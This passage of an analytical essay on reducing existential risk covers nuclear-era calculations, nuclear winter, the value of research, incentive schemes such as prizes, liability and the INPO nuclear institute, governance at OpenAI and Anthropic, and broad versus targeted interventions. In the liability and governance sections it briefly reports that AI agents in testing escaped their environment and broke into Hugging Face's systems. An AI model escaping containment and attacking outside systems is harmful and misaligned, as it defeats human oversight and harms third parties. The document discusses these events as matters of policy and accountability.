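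Los Alamos did make a serious mistake nine years later. The designers of the Castle Bravo bomb expected an explosion of about 6 megatons and got 15, because they had assumed that one form of lithium in the fuel would contribute almost nothing. Using pessimistic numbers protects a calculation against poor data, but not against leaving out an important reaction. The 1946 report ended by calling further work "highly desirable", because the argument was complicated and had little experimental support.

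### Nuclear winter

The physicists at Los Alamos could settle their question by showing that one number was always larger than another. Predicting the climate after a nuclear war involves many more steps, and researchers have revised their predictions several times.

In December 1983, Richard Turco, Brian Toon, Thomas Ackerman, James Pollack and Carl Sagan published a study of these effects in *Science*. They estimated how much dust and smoke the explosions and fires would produce, how much sunlight this would block, and how far temperatures would fall. After a war of several thousand megatons, daylight could drop to a few per cent of normal and land temperatures could fall to between −15 and −25 °C, a result they called nuclear winter.

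Their model treated the atmosphere as a single column of air, with no winds to spread the smoke unevenly and no oceans to keep the coasts warm. In 1986 Starley Thompson and Stephen Schneider used a three-dimensional model and found much milder cooling, closer to autumn than winter. They considered the most apocalyptic conclusions of the original study extremely improbable.

The original team published its own revision in 1990. It now expected summer temperatures on land at northern middle latitudes to fall by an average of 10–20 °C, which would still ruin harvests.

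Alan Robock and colleagues returned to the question in 2007 with a modern climate model. They found that a large nuclear war could cool the planet by 7–8 °C for several years, because sunlight would heat the smoke and lift it to where rain couldn't wash it out. In 2022, Lili Xia, Robock and others estimated that more than five billion people could starve after a nuclear war between the United States and Russia.

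Those results assume that a very large amount of smoke reaches the upper atmosphere. In 2018, Jon Reisner and colleagues at Los Alamos simulated the fires from a smaller war, between India and Pakistan. They found that little of the smoke would rise high enough to cause lasting cooling. Much of the remaining dispute is therefore about how cities burn, which a better climate model cannot settle.

The effect of nuclear winter research on policy is hard to measure. Mikhail Gorbachev later said that learning about nuclear winter had encouraged Soviet leaders to act, and the world's stockpile of nuclear weapons began to shrink after 1986. But he also had economic and political reasons to want fewer weapons. The US Defense Department told Congress in 1985 that the same research supported the existing policy of deterrence.

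Both governments already had overwhelming reasons to avoid an all-out nuclear war, so the research, like a study in the bottom row of the table, could add little to that decision. It was more useful for less obvious questions, such as whether a country could survive its own successful first strike. It also gave countries far from the fighting a reason to plan for several years without normal harvests. That advice has held up better than the original temperature estimates, which have since been revised, because a drop of 10 °C would be enough to cause a famine.

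### When research doesn't help

Sometimes no decision depends on a study's result. For example, a foundation may commission a study of a programme that it intends to fund whatever the researchers find. It could check for this by writing down beforehand which results would change its mind. If it can't think of any, it should spend the study's budget on something else.

In other cases a decision does depend on the answer, but the research does not persuade the people making it. Muehlhauser has said that unpublished research on AI governance goals usually failed to convince anyone who did not already sympathise with its conclusions. Rozendal and colleagues accept that people may already know enough to act, while too few are willing or able to do so. If so, lobbying would be more useful than further research. In *Big Picture AI Safety*, a set of 17 interviews, a few interviewees said that the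 field already spends too much time on theories about how its work will have an effect.

Even a persuasive answer can come too late. In the original example, a year-long study by researchers who are right 80% of the time makes the choice worth 4 units. If there is a 30% chance that the government will lose its opportunity to act during that year, the choice is worth 0.7 × 4 = 2.8 units. A quick study that is right 70% of the time makes the choice worth 3 units, so it is better than the year-long study if it finishes in time.

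Rozendal and colleagues were reluctant to assume there was little time left. They thought that hasty action was often harmful and that many promising strategies needed years to work. They made an exception for when somebody else was about to do something hard to reverse, such as passing a badly designed law. A researcher may then do more good by giving her best guess before the vote than by finishing her study after it. Time for AI research also looks short to respondents to the 2026 survey, whose median date for an even chance of AGI was 2033. That is only two years after a five-year project begun in 2026 would end.

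Research can also help people who would do harm. In 2011, two teams of virologists announced that they had altered H5N1 bird flu so it could spread through the air between ferrets. They wanted to know whether the virus could start a human pandemic, which would help governments decide how closely to watch for it. The same results might have helped someone make a dangerous virus. An American advisory board first asked the journals to leave out the details, then supported publishing revised versions in 2012.

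A planner should subtract the expected harm from the value of such a study, as with the laboratory guide that might help a thief. Showing the results to only one government might avoid the harm, but then other researchers could not check them and other governments could not use them.

Rozendal and colleagues worry that researchers who exaggerate uncertainty will make careful people hesitate while careless ones go ahead. If a company postpones a risky experiment after reading such a study, a less cautious rival may run it first.

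## Building organisations that are rewarded for reducing risk

A company that postpones a risky experiment usually loses sales or its lead over rivals. People who don't want to rely on its goodwill can try to make caution profitable, or set up an organisation that earns its income by reducing the risk. Both approaches need someone to pay and a measurement on which to base the payments. If the payments continue, the work can continue after the founder has left.

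In 1894 the engineer William Merrill set up a laboratory in Chicago to test electrical equipment. Fire insurers paid for it because they lost money whenever a building burned down. Manufacturers later paid for tests too, because insurers and building inspectors looked for the laboratory's mark. Merrill died in 1923, but the laboratory, Underwriters Laboratories, still tests products. Its staff may care a great deal about fires, but it would have a financial reason to test products even if they didn't.

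### Why prevented catastrophes are hard to pay for

Fires happen often enough for insurers to see whether tested appliances cause fewer of them, but nobody can make the same comparison for existential catastrophes. If a programme cuts a risk from 1% a year to 0.5%, the chance of avoiding catastrophe for ten years rises from about 90% to about 95%. Because there will probably be no catastrophe either way, a funder who pays by results can't tell whether the programme worked.

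The benefit also goes to everyone, including people who paid nothing. Suppose a $1 billion project would reduce a risk by an amount worth $10 to each of the world's 8 billion people. The total benefit is $80 billion, but a country with 1% of the world's population gains only $0.8 billion, which is less than the project would cost it to fund alone. Each country therefore has a reason to wait for others to pay.

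Finally, fire insurance works because the insurer still exists after the fire. After human extinction, no insurer or company would be left to pay compensation, and nobody would be left to claim it. Smaller disasters raise a milder version of this problem. A company with $10 billion can't lose more than $10 billion, so it has little financial reason to worry more about a $1 trillion accident than about a $10 billion one.

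People who design payments for reducing risk reward something they can observe, such as a delivered vaccine or a passed inspection. An organisation may do well on that measure without reducing the risk much.

### Prizes and purchase commitments

With a prize, a sponsor announces what it wants and pays whoever achieves it. With an advance purchase commitment, the sponsor promises to buy a product that doesn't exist yet, or that nobody makes in large enough quantities. Companies risk their own money on the attempt, and the sponsor doesn't need to guess which of them will succeed.

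In 2009 several governments and the Gates Foundation committed $1.5 billion to raise the price companies would get for pneumococcal vaccines in poor countries. The economists Kremer, Levin and Snyder estimated in 2020 that more than 150 million children had received the vaccines, saving 700,000 lives. Some of those children would have been vaccinated anyway. Drug companies were already developing the vaccines for rich countries, so the commitment probably did more to get factories built than to get new vaccines invented.

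A purchase commitment for a rarer danger, anthrax, went worse. In 2004 the US government agreed to pay a small company, VaxGen, $877.5 million for 75 million doses of a new vaccine. VaxGen ran into technical problems and missed a deadline for starting a clinical trial, and the government cancelled the contract in 2006, which spared taxpayers most of the bill but left them without the vaccine.

The sponsor of a prize also has to define success in advance. That is feasible for an anthrax vaccine, but much harder for a method of controlling AI systems more capable than any that exist. A method could pass every test in the rules and still fail on the first system capable enough to be dangerous.

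### Paying for impact afterwards

It is often easier to recognise good work once somebody has done it. In 2014 the AI researcher Paul Christiano proposed certificates of impact, which would work like this:

1. A team starts a project and issues a certificate that stands for the credit for it.
2. An investor buys the certificate, and the team spends the money on the work.
3. Years later, a funder judges how much good the project did and buys the certificate at a price to match.

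The investor profits by spotting good projects early, so the funder benefits from the investor's judgement as well as its own. Christiano and Katja Grace tried a small version in 2015, buying shares of the credit for completed projects. The cryptocurrency project Optimism has since paid out tens of millions of dollars' worth of its tokens for useful software that people were already using. Optimism can see how many people use a program, but a funder who wants to reward a prevented pandemic has to rely on its own opinion of what would have happened otherwise.

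A worse problem is that a certificate's value can't fall below zero, even if the project does harm. Suppose a project has a 50% chance of doing 10 units of good and a 50% chance of doing 20 units of harm. Its expected value is −5, so nobody should start it. But the certificate will be worth either 10 or nothing, so an investor should be willing to pay up to 5 for it. Ofer and Cotton-Barratt made this objection in 2022.

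The funder could instead pay according to what the project looked likely to do at the start, which would make this certificate worthless. That solves the problem, but the funder then has to make the difficult forecast that certificates were supposed to spare it. Paying this way would be especially important for projects that risk extinction, because if a project has a 10% chance of killing everyone, any funder alive to judge it afterwards will see that it killed nobody.

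### Liability and insurance

If the law makes a company pay for the harm it causes, the company may buy insurance. The insurer then has a reason to inspect the company and charge it more if it is careless. The Hartford Steam Boiler Inspection and Insurance Company has done this since 1866. It employs engineers to look for dangerous boilers, and each customer's premium depends on past claims and the engineers' opinion.

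Making companies pay for the harm they cause fails when the harm is too large for them to pay for. *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (Weil, 2024) proposes that courts award extra damages for smaller accidents that could have been much worse. Suppose careless testing causes 1,000 small accidents for every catastrophe that costs $1 trillion. If a court added $1 billion to the damages for each small accident, the company would face the full expected cost of its carelessness before any catastrophe happened. However, the court would have to estimate how close each accident came to being a catastrophe, and some catastrophes might happen without any smaller accidents first.

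A case in California may show how far courts will hold AI companies liable for the risks they create. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped from their test environment and broke into the computers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026), the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November, calling the attack "entirely foreseeable" and accusing the company of creating a public nuisance. The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* reports that OpenAI's spokesperson said the suit singled the company out for a problem that every major AI company has found. No court has yet ruled on the allegations. Bonta is relying on existing law, so even if he wins, the court may make OpenAI pay only for the harm its agents caused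 and not for harm they might have caused.

### Certification and audit

In the fourth design, an auditor checks a company against a standard, and companies that fail are rejected by customers or barred by law. The company normally pays for the audit, which gives the auditor a reason to be lenient, because an auditor who fails too many clients will lose business.

Duflo and colleagues (2013) tested a remedy in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories had to hire auditors to measure their pollution. For some of the factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had other engineers repeat some of the measurements. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the legal limit, and their factories cut their pollution. The remedy depended partly on being able to repeat the measurements, and auditors may have no comparable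 way to check how likely an AI system is to escape human control.

### The nuclear operators' institute

The American nuclear industry has used inspection and insurance together for more than forty years. In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted after a valve stuck open. A similar valve had stuck at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio eighteen months earlier, but nobody had properly warned the operators at Three Mile Island.

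That December, US utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to share such warnings and raise standards. They feared that one more serious accident would turn the public against all of them, and Joseph Rees called his 1994 book about INPO *Hostages of Each Other*.

About every two years, a team of INPO staff and engineers from other utilities spends around two weeks at each plant. They watch people work and compare it with the best practice elsewhere. INPO then rates the plant from 1 (best) to 5. It keeps the reports confidential but tells the industry's chief executives how each plant did, so the head of a badly run plant has to face the other executives.

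A bad rating also costs a utility money. The utilities own an insurance company, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, which covers damage to their plants. It requires its customers to belong to INPO and considers INPO's ratings when setting premiums. A federal law, the Price–Anderson Act, also makes all reactor owners contribute if an accident at one plant does more damage to the public than that plant's insurance covers. Each utility therefore has a direct financial interest in how the others run their plants.

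Peer pressure wasn't always enough. INPO criticised the management of the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years without much result. In 1987 the government's Nuclear Regulatory Commission closed the plant because operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO's president then wrote to the utility blaming its senior managers, and the utility's chairman and president soon left. INPO seems to have been much more persuasive once the regulator had closed the plant.

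Safety did improve, with unplanned emergency shutdowns falling from about seven per reactor in 1980 to less than one a year by the late 1990s. It is hard to say how much of this INPO caused, because every utility with a reactor joined, which left no comparison group, and the government tightened its own rules at the same time. Utilities also had a financial reason to prevent shutdowns, since they lose money whenever a reactor is shut down. *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety* (Hausman, 2014) found that plants did not become less safe when they were sold to companies competing in electricity markets, where reliability matters even more to profits.

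The absence of another meltdown is weaker evidence than it sounds. American reactors have run for roughly 4,600 reactor-years since 1980. If the chance of a meltdown had been 1 in 10,000 per reactor-year, the chance of seeing none would still have been about 63%. There was also at least one narrow escape, in 2002, when workers at Davis-Besse found that acid had eaten almost through the reactor's steel lid after years of visits by both INPO and the regulator.

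INPO also had an advantage that would be hard to reproduce in AI. In the 1980s most American utilities had a monopoly in their own area, so they lost little by helping each other. AI companies compete for the same customers, and each would rather keep its best methods to itself.

### OpenAI: a charity in control of a company

The founders of OpenAI and Anthropic wanted to make advanced AI safe, but both companies earn most of their money by making it more useful, which usually means more powerful. Their supporters argue that safety researchers need access to the most capable systems, and that a careful company can influence its rivals and the law. But customers don't pay either company to prevent a catastrophe, so both have given some control to people who are not supposed to care about profit.

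OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit and created a for-profit subsidiary in 2019. In October 2025 it turned the subsidiary into OpenAI Group, a public benefit corporation, whose directors must pursue a stated public purpose as well as returns for shareholders. The nonprofit, now the OpenAI Foundation, appoints all of the Group's directors and can replace them at any time. OpenAI's *Our structure* says that the change allows the company to raise capital and attract talented staff. *We got California to intervene about OpenAI's corporate switch from nonprofit status* (Bracy, 2026) points out that the Foundation would keep control of the board even if it sold its 26% stake, because its power comes from a separate class of share.

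The attorneys general of California and Delaware obtained further conditions before allowing the change. The Group's directors may not consider stockholders' financial interests on questions of safety. Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure* describes how the Foundation's safety committee can also stop OpenAI from releasing a model that the company's own rules would allow.

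The committee has used these powers, according to its chair, Zico Kolter. Not For Private Gain (2026), a coalition that criticises the restructuring, cites his court testimony that the committee has twice formally asked for a model to be delayed and met no resistance. But the committee's members are part-time, and the coalition found no public sign that the committee has its own staff. The coalition doesn't know whether anybody told the committee about earlier escapes before the attack on Hugging Face.

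In September 2026 Christiano, who had proposed the certificates of impact, joined the Foundation's board and its safety committee. *OpenAI Report Card*, produced by campaigners, says that he and Kolter are the only two of the Foundation's 11 directors who don't also sit on the Group's board. Ellen Aprill, a professor of tax law, doubts that directors on both boards can keep the two roles separate. She told Stokel-Walker (2026), in *As Anthropic Goes Public*, that "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits."

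The Foundation also gets richer as the company grows. Its stake is worth close to $200 billion, and it will receive more shares if the price has risen more than tenfold after 15 years. Delaying a dangerous model for a long time could therefore cost the Foundation billions of dollars it hoped to give away.

The board's legal powers have also failed once. In November 2023 it dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, but he returned within days after employees and investors revolted. A later review concluded that the directors dismissed him because they had lost trust in him, not because of concerns about AI safety. Still, his return may discourage directors from trying to stop a popular chief executive again. As Stokel-Walker explains, Altman or somebody he designates normally decides whether a model is safe enough to release, so the committee has to intervene to block a release.

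### Anthropic: a trust, seven founders and public investors

Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic, a public benefit corporation, in 2021. It first sold shares to the public in November 2026. The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026) reports that a Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company, elects four of the seven directors, and that the seven founders have 50.1% of the votes on most other matters. Public investors therefore can't outvote the founders on those matters.

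The trust cannot dismiss the chief executive, Dario Amodei, but it could in principle elect directors who would. Its board majority may be less secure than it looks. *Anthropic IPO Filings Detail Governance Structure and Public Benefit Trust* (Head Topics) reports that the trust can appoint or remove one of its four directors only with the consent of a committee that the founders are expected to control. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) also concludes from the company's prospectus that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. Kevin Frazier, a law specialist interviewed by Stokel-Walker, found nothing in the prospectus that requires managers to ask the board before releasing a dangerous model.

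This makes the founders' judgement very important. Supporters can reasonably say that the founders are protecting the company from investors who care less about safety. But the founders also face financial pressure. Anthropic has committed to about $895 billion of purchases and leases, mostly for computing. Of that, $69.8 billion falls due within a year, which is about a year's revenue at its third-quarter rate. Anthropic had $131.8 billion in cash and short-term investments before the share sale, which raised another $81.3 billion, so it could afford to delay a model for some months. A pause of several years would be much harder to afford.

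#### The pledge to pause

In its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic promised to pause development if it could not put adequate safeguards in place. It dropped this promise in version 3.0, in February 2026. Semafor (2026), in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. Anthropic argues that if careful companies stop while others carry on, the least careful will set the pace.

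Critics answer that companies are most tempted to cut corners when their rivals are close behind, which is when Anthropic no longer promises to stop. Every other company can use the same argument. If all of them would prefer a general pause but none will go first, they are in the same trap as the four rescuers who each joined a mission because the other three had.

Anthropic's argument is strong as a prediction about one company pausing alone, but weaker as a reason to drop the pledge. A public promise to stop might have made it easier for others to promise the same, and a company that actually stopped would have given governments a warning that was hard to ignore. Nobody knows whether either would have happened.

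The company's later statements are not entirely consistent. Mowshowitz reads the prospectus as saying that Anthropic will let outside evaluators work inside the company whatever its rivals do, but will slow down only if the whole industry does. On the day the shares began trading, Amodei promised to pace the training and release of models, "taking as long as is necessary" to be confident that they were safe, as quoted in Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*. He did not make this conditional on other companies' actions. NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* reports that the prospectus warns investors that the company's public purpose may lead it to delay or abandon profitable opportunities. That warning should make it harder for shareholders to complain if Amodei keeps his promise, but it does not require him to keep it.

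### What the audit measures of 2026 add

In July 2026 Illinois became the first US state to require outside audits of the largest AI developers. The law applies to companies that train a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and have annual revenue above $500 million. From January 2028, an independent auditor must check every year whether each company is following its own safety framework. The company must publish a summary of the audit report and give the full report to the state's attorney general and emergency management agency (National Law Review, *Illinois Raises the Bar for Frontier AI Governance*).

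According to EIN Presswire's *New Law Establishes AI Safety and Transparency Standards*, the fines are up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Anthropic took in $3 million about every 23 minutes in the third quarter of 2026, so the fines alone are unlikely to change its plans. The reports may matter more, because an attorney general who already has an auditor's warning on file would find it easier to bring a case like California's.

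The auditor checks the company against a framework that the company wrote, so a less demanding framework makes the audit easier to pass. OpenAI published a new framework on the day the Illinois House approved the law, according to Mondaq's *Illinois Imposes Transparency And Safety Obligations On Frontier AI Systems*. Not For Private Gain calls it a watered-down version of OpenAI's older framework and objects that it mostly covers released models. OpenAI had not released the models that attacked Hugging Face. Illinois partly closes this gap by requiring companies to send it regular summaries of the risks from models they use internally.

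The White House Accord on Super Intelligence addresses some of the same issues. President Trump and executives from six companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, signed it on 29 September 2026. Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) describes its four layers: controls on the models, an internal team to check the controls, an outside auditor to check both, and a committee of independent directors to make sure the company fixes any problems. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it has no legal force or formal means of enforcement.

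It became a little more definite on 3 December, when the companies agreed to hire their auditors by the end of the year and to have minimum internal standards in place by 31 January 2027. They will also "aim to" hold the first meetings of the directors' committees by then, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026).

A deadline may help a safety team get money and attention from its own managers. But the companies will choose and pay their auditors, as the factories in Gujarat did before the experiment. The accord doesn't give companies ratings to compare or cheaper insurance for doing well. Some of this could still come later, since the companies have agreed to meet regularly and set standards, and INPO was also voluntary at first. But the utilities that joined INPO already answered to a regulator that could close their plants.

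## Improving society in general as a way to reduce risk

Peace, better schools, wiser governments and faster science might reduce many dangers at once, including some that nobody has thought of yet, whereas auditors and insurers can only act on dangers that somebody has already identified. But more steps separate these broad improvements from any particular catastrophe than separate other kinds of indirect action, so it is harder to tell how much they help.

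### Risk factors

A risk factor is something that raises other risks, whether or not it could destroy humanity by itself. War between great powers is the usual example. Such a war could become nuclear, and it could lead governments to develop biological weapons or use poorly tested AI systems.

A planner can find out how much a factor contributes to risk by comparing the size of each risk with and without the factor, adding up the differences, and multiplying the sum by the chance that the factor occurs. This table uses invented figures for the next century.

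| Risk of existential catastrophe | If there is a great-power war | If there isn't | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | 1% | 0.1% | 0.9 points |
| Engineered pandemics | 3% | 2% | 1 point |
| AI | 12% | 10% | 2 points |
| **Sum** | | | **3.9 points** |

A 30% chance of such a war contributes 0.3 × 3.9, or about 1.2 percentage points, to total risk. The exact figure is nearer 1.1 because the risks overlap. Cutting the chance of war to 29% would therefore reduce total risk by about 0.04 percentage points.

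A nuclear specialist who looked only at the first row would see less than a quarter of the benefit of peace. Adding the 1.1 points to the risks from nuclear weapons, pandemics and AI would count them twice, because any overall estimate for one of those risks already includes the futures with a war. Some differences could also be negative. For example, a war that destroyed chip factories might delay dangerous AI.

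According to 80,000 Hours' *Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity’s potential futures*, Ord estimates that great-power wars contribute more than one percentage point to existential risk over the next hundred years. This is necessarily a judgement, because nobody has seen how such a war would affect the risk from AI. The estimate also measures the size of the problem rather than how much one person can reduce it. A campaigner who removes a millionth of the chance of war removes only about a millionth of that percentage point.

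### Education, foresight and health

Greaves and Tarsney (2023), in *Minimal and Expansive Longtermism*, ask how many kinds of action can predictably improve the far future. They think the case is strongest for reducing existential risks from technology, but that several general improvements would probably reduce those risks too:

- Better education would give voters more reason to demand good policies on nuclear weapons and pandemics, and would produce more people able to carry them out.
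- Better forecasting could show earlier when advanced AI will arrive and who will build it.
- Settling regional conflicts, protecting democracy and encouraging cultural exchange could all make a great-power war less likely.
- Better health systems would detect a new disease quickly wherever it appeared.

Millett and Snyder-Beattie estimated in 2017 the effect of bringing every country's health system up to the minimum standards of the International Health Regulations, which more than half of countries did not meet. Even counting only the reduction in extinction risk from pandemics, the project would save more expected lives per dollar than bed nets on most of the risk estimates they considered. Greaves and Tarsney find this convincing. However, the calculation doesn't show that better health systems reduce the risk more cheaply than direct work such as screening DNA orders, which is what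 matters to someone who has already decided to work on pandemics.

Greaves and Tarsney think it is fairly clear whether most general improvements to society raise or lower existential risk, but not by how much. Education and peace also help people now, so governments and charities already spend heavily on them. An extra dollar may therefore achieve so little that it does less good than a dollar spent on bed nets, even after counting its effect on existential risk. Greaves and Tarsney name long-term forecasting and health systems in poor countries as exceptions, because both still lack money or attention.

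### Beckstead's argument for broad work

Beckstead offers a more ambitious argument, which doesn't depend on tracing effects to particular risks. It goes roughly like this:

1. Humanity may survive for millions of years or longer, so most of the value at stake lies in the far future.
2. What matters most is therefore how our actions change the long-run course of civilisation. An existential catastrophe is an extreme change of course, but there are smaller ones.
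3. Some smaller changes last, because values and institutions can be hard to reverse. The US Constitution could easily have been a different document, and it is now difficult to amend.
4. People can't predict most of these changes. Nobody alive at the time could have foreseen how the life of Jesus would affect the modern world.
5. The worse people are at predicting something, the less their plans should depend on specific predictions about it.
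6. So the best plan may be to improve education, science, politics and moral values in general.

He held this conclusion tentatively, since it is also very hard to say how ordinary good works affect the far future. In a talk later that year, *How to compare broad and targeted attempts to shape the far future*, Beckstead (2013) described a choice between working on specific pivotal challenges and improving humanity's capacity to meet a wide range of them.

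The argument supports broad work on existential risk less than it first appears to. Steps 3 and 4 are about small changes of course, which are numerous and mostly unpredictable. There are far fewer ways for humanity to go extinct, and people can already name some of the most likely ones. Someone who cares mainly about survival could accept the first two steps and still choose a specific project. Step 5 is also a problem for broad work, because broad work itself relies on the prediction that better educated or richer people will use their advantages to make the world safer.

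### What someone could have done in 1500 or 1800

The main evidence for step 4 comes from imagining altruists in the past. Beckstead's example, quoted on the EA Forum page on broad and narrow interventions, is a person in 1500 who reads about a telephone in a novel and wants future people to communicate that well. Designing telephones would waste his time. He would do better to become a teacher or to oppose political and religious threats to science.

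In *Charity Cost-Effectiveness in an Uncertain World*, Tomasik (2013) imagines an effective altruist in 1800, who would know almost nothing of modern physics, biology or economics. If he tried to pick the specific issue that would matter most centuries later, he would almost certainly be wrong. But he might guess that world peace, philosophical reflection and institutions for cooperation would be valuable.

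The writer Gwern Branwen describes an Englishman in 1500 who spends his life studying the Devil to prevent the end of the world. He could have made a small contribution by working, investing or making scientific discoveries, because economic growth eventually paid for vaccines and space programmes.

These writers agree that the specific projects would have failed, but disagree about what to do instead. Branwen recommends growth and science. Tomasik leaves technology and growth off his list because he doesn't know whether speeding them up is good or bad. The growth that paid for vaccines also paid for nuclear weapons, so Branwen's Englishman would have helped to hasten both. His example shows that growth made it possible to reduce existential risk, but growth also created most of today's risk.

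The examples also involve gaps of centuries. Tomasik doubts that we can pick a specific issue "more than a few decades out", though he accepts that anyone able to do so would have a very valuable opportunity. Over shorter periods, specific plans sometimes work well. In 1998 NASA set out to find 90% of the near-Earth asteroids at least a kilometre wide, and it had done so by about 2011. This took a dedicated search, which general improvements such as better schools would not have replaced.

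Tomasik has another reason for thinking that specific projects are less special than they look. In 2008 he asked people at the Singularity Institute what they were doing that was so important, and they described work in mathematics, philosophy and cognitive science much like what academics were already doing. He first concluded that the institute's work wasn't very important. Later he decided instead that the academics' work mattered more than he had realised, since both added to the wisdom that later generations would need. His view is plausible for basic research, where one field's ideas often help another, but much less so for a biologist who refuses a dangerous DNA order, because hardly anyone outside her field happens to be doing anything similar.

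### Ord's replies

Ord answers the arguments from the past in *The Precipice* (2020), which the EA Forum page summarises. He thinks the comparison is misleading because most existential risk now comes from technologies developed since about the mid-twentieth century. In 1500 the threats to humanity's survival were natural, such as asteroids, and nobody could have done anything about them, whereas people today can work on technologies that already exist.

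The argument for working on specific risks is good for the risks we know about but weaker for later ones. Someone in 1930 would probably not have predicted nuclear weapons, engineered pandemics or AI, and people today may be no better at predicting the dangers of 2120. But specific work would be a poor choice only if unknown risks made up nearly all of the total. If they account for a third of the risk over the next century, specific projects can still address the other two thirds.

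Ord also points out that broad work receives tens of thousands of times more funding than targeted work. He concludes that people who disagree moderately about which is better in principle should still favour targeted work, because it is so neglected.

How much the funding gap matters depends on how quickly the returns to extra spending diminish. If each doubling of spending produces the same amount of progress, the value of the next dollar is inversely proportional to the amount already spent. Another dollar then achieves 1/10,000 as much in a field with 10,000 times the funding, if the two fields are otherwise equally promising. If progress instead rises with the square root of spending, the next dollar achieves 1/100 as much. On either assumption, another dollar could still do less good in broad work than in targeted work, even if broad work is much more important than Ord thinks.

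Targeted work has more money now than when Ord wrote. Coefficient Giving alone expects to give about $1 billion to AI work in 2026. But the world still spends more than $5 trillion a year on education, over 5,000 times that amount.

The weak point in Ord's reply is that it groups very different things together as "broad work". Spending on school buildings, for example, does not make long-term forecasting less neglected. His argument is a strong reason not to give to education in general, but it does not rule out the exceptions that Greaves and Tarsney identify.

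### Effects other than survival

Peace and good institutions might also make the future better if humanity survives, a benefit that estimates of existential risk leave out. *Beyond Existential Risk* argues that this omission would be harmless only if almost every possible future were either nearly worthless or close to one very high value, a claim it calls Dichotomy. There would then be little to gain from improving a future that was already going to be good.

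One defence of Dichotomy is that any reasonably good civilisation will eventually discover what is best and do it. The reply in the paper is that a permanent dictator might discover what is best and not care, or might avoid finding out. Another defence is that value has a ceiling, so most futures in which humanity flourishes are close to it. But suffering doesn't seem to have a matching limit, so bad futures could still differ greatly in value.

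A third defence is that the best uses of resources are perhaps a thousand times better than ordinary ones, so any future without them would be almost worthless by comparison. The paper leaves this question open, but notes that different groups may divide up the resources. If people with good values ended up with 30% of the resources instead of 20%, the future could be 50% better, even if humanity's chance of survival stayed the same.

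Improvements of this kind matter for the far future only if they last. Greaves and Tarsney saw no clear mechanism that would make better values or institutions as permanent as extinction. They added that people have been trying to change both for thousands of years, in opposing directions. *Beyond Existential Risk* suggests two mechanisms. AGI systems could enforce a constitution indefinitely, because they could store exact copies of themselves and check that their goals hadn't changed. And if star systems are easier to defend than to attack, the first division of space between groups could be permanent. The paper considers something like this at least as likely to happen this century as human extinction. Its arguments make such permanence seem possible, but give much less indication of how probable it is.

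If the paper is right, institutions matter more than we would judge from their effect on survival alone. But unlike Beckstead's sixth step, this doesn't favour broad work, because most of the paper's proposals are fairly specific. They include a temporary ban on claiming resources in space, and clauses that would make treaties on the rights of digital beings expire unless governments renewed them. Anyone who can name the decisions that will determine the future's course no longer has the problem described in step 4.

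### Does faster science raise or lower extinction risk?

Speeding up progress is another way to influence the long-term future, as Ord notes in *Shaping humanity's longterm trajectory*. Greaves and Tarsney doubt that this is worth much by itself while humanity stays on Earth, since living standards and population will eventually level off and faster growth only gets us there sooner. Its effect on existential risk could matter more, but they can't tell whether it would raise or lower the risk. Leopold Aschenbrenner argued in 2020 that richer societies spend more on safety, so growth could shorten the period of greatest danger. But if the values of governments and companies are gradually improving, faster growth means that AGI will arrive before those values have improved as much.

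In *The Returns to Science In the Presence of Technological Risks*, Clancy (2024) tries to determine whether science does more good than harm, given the danger of engineered pandemics. He compares the world as it is with one in which science stops for a year. The pause leaves people somewhat poorer and less healthy, but it also delays by a year what he calls the time of perils, when many more people will be able to engineer deadly viruses.

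He took his estimates of the danger from a tournament in which superforecasters, who have good records of short-term prediction, debated existential risks with specialists. Without the time of perils, a dollar spent on science would do about 69 times as much good as a dollar given to someone earning $50,000 a year. The table gives the results from his more realistic model of health.

| Source of forecasts | Value of a dollar of science, counting deaths but not extinction | Annual risk of extinction in the time of perils | Value of the future above which faster science does harm |
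|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 68 | 1 in 625,000 | About 19,000 years of today's global wellbeing |
| Specialists | 48 | 1 in 4,375 | About 95 years of today's global wellbeing |

Deaths alone never come close to outweighing the benefits of science in the model, but the risk of extinction can. By the specialists' estimates, one more year of peril has a 1 in 4,375 chance of destroying the future. If that future is worth 95 years of today's global wellbeing, the expected loss is 95/4,375 of a year, or about eight days, which is roughly what a year of science is worth in the model. Most people who work on existential risk think the future is worth far more than 95 years, and many would put it above 19,000.

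#### Why the risk must fall by 2%

Faster science could make up for the extra year in the time of perils by making every year of that period safer. Clancy calculates that a programme that speeds science up by one year will increase overall extinction risk unless it also cuts the annual risk by about 2%.

The 2% comes from how long the danger lasts. In the model, the time of perils continues until something such as transformative AI changes the world so much that past trends are no longer a guide. The chance of this is about 2% a year, so the danger lasts 50 years on average. Delaying its start by a year would reduce the average to 49. For 50 years at the lower risk to be no worse than 49 years at the original risk, the annual risk must be at least 2% lower. The answer is almost the same for the superforecasters and the specialists, because it hardly depends on the size of the risk.

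This result depends on the assumed 2% chance each year that the period will end. If the chance were 10%, the danger would last 10 years on average instead of 9, and faster science would have to cut the annual risk by 10% to offset the extra year. The AI safety leaders surveyed in 2026, whose median date for AGI was 2033, would presumably choose a figure closer to 10% than to 2%. The total danger would then be smaller, but faster science would be less likely to reduce it.

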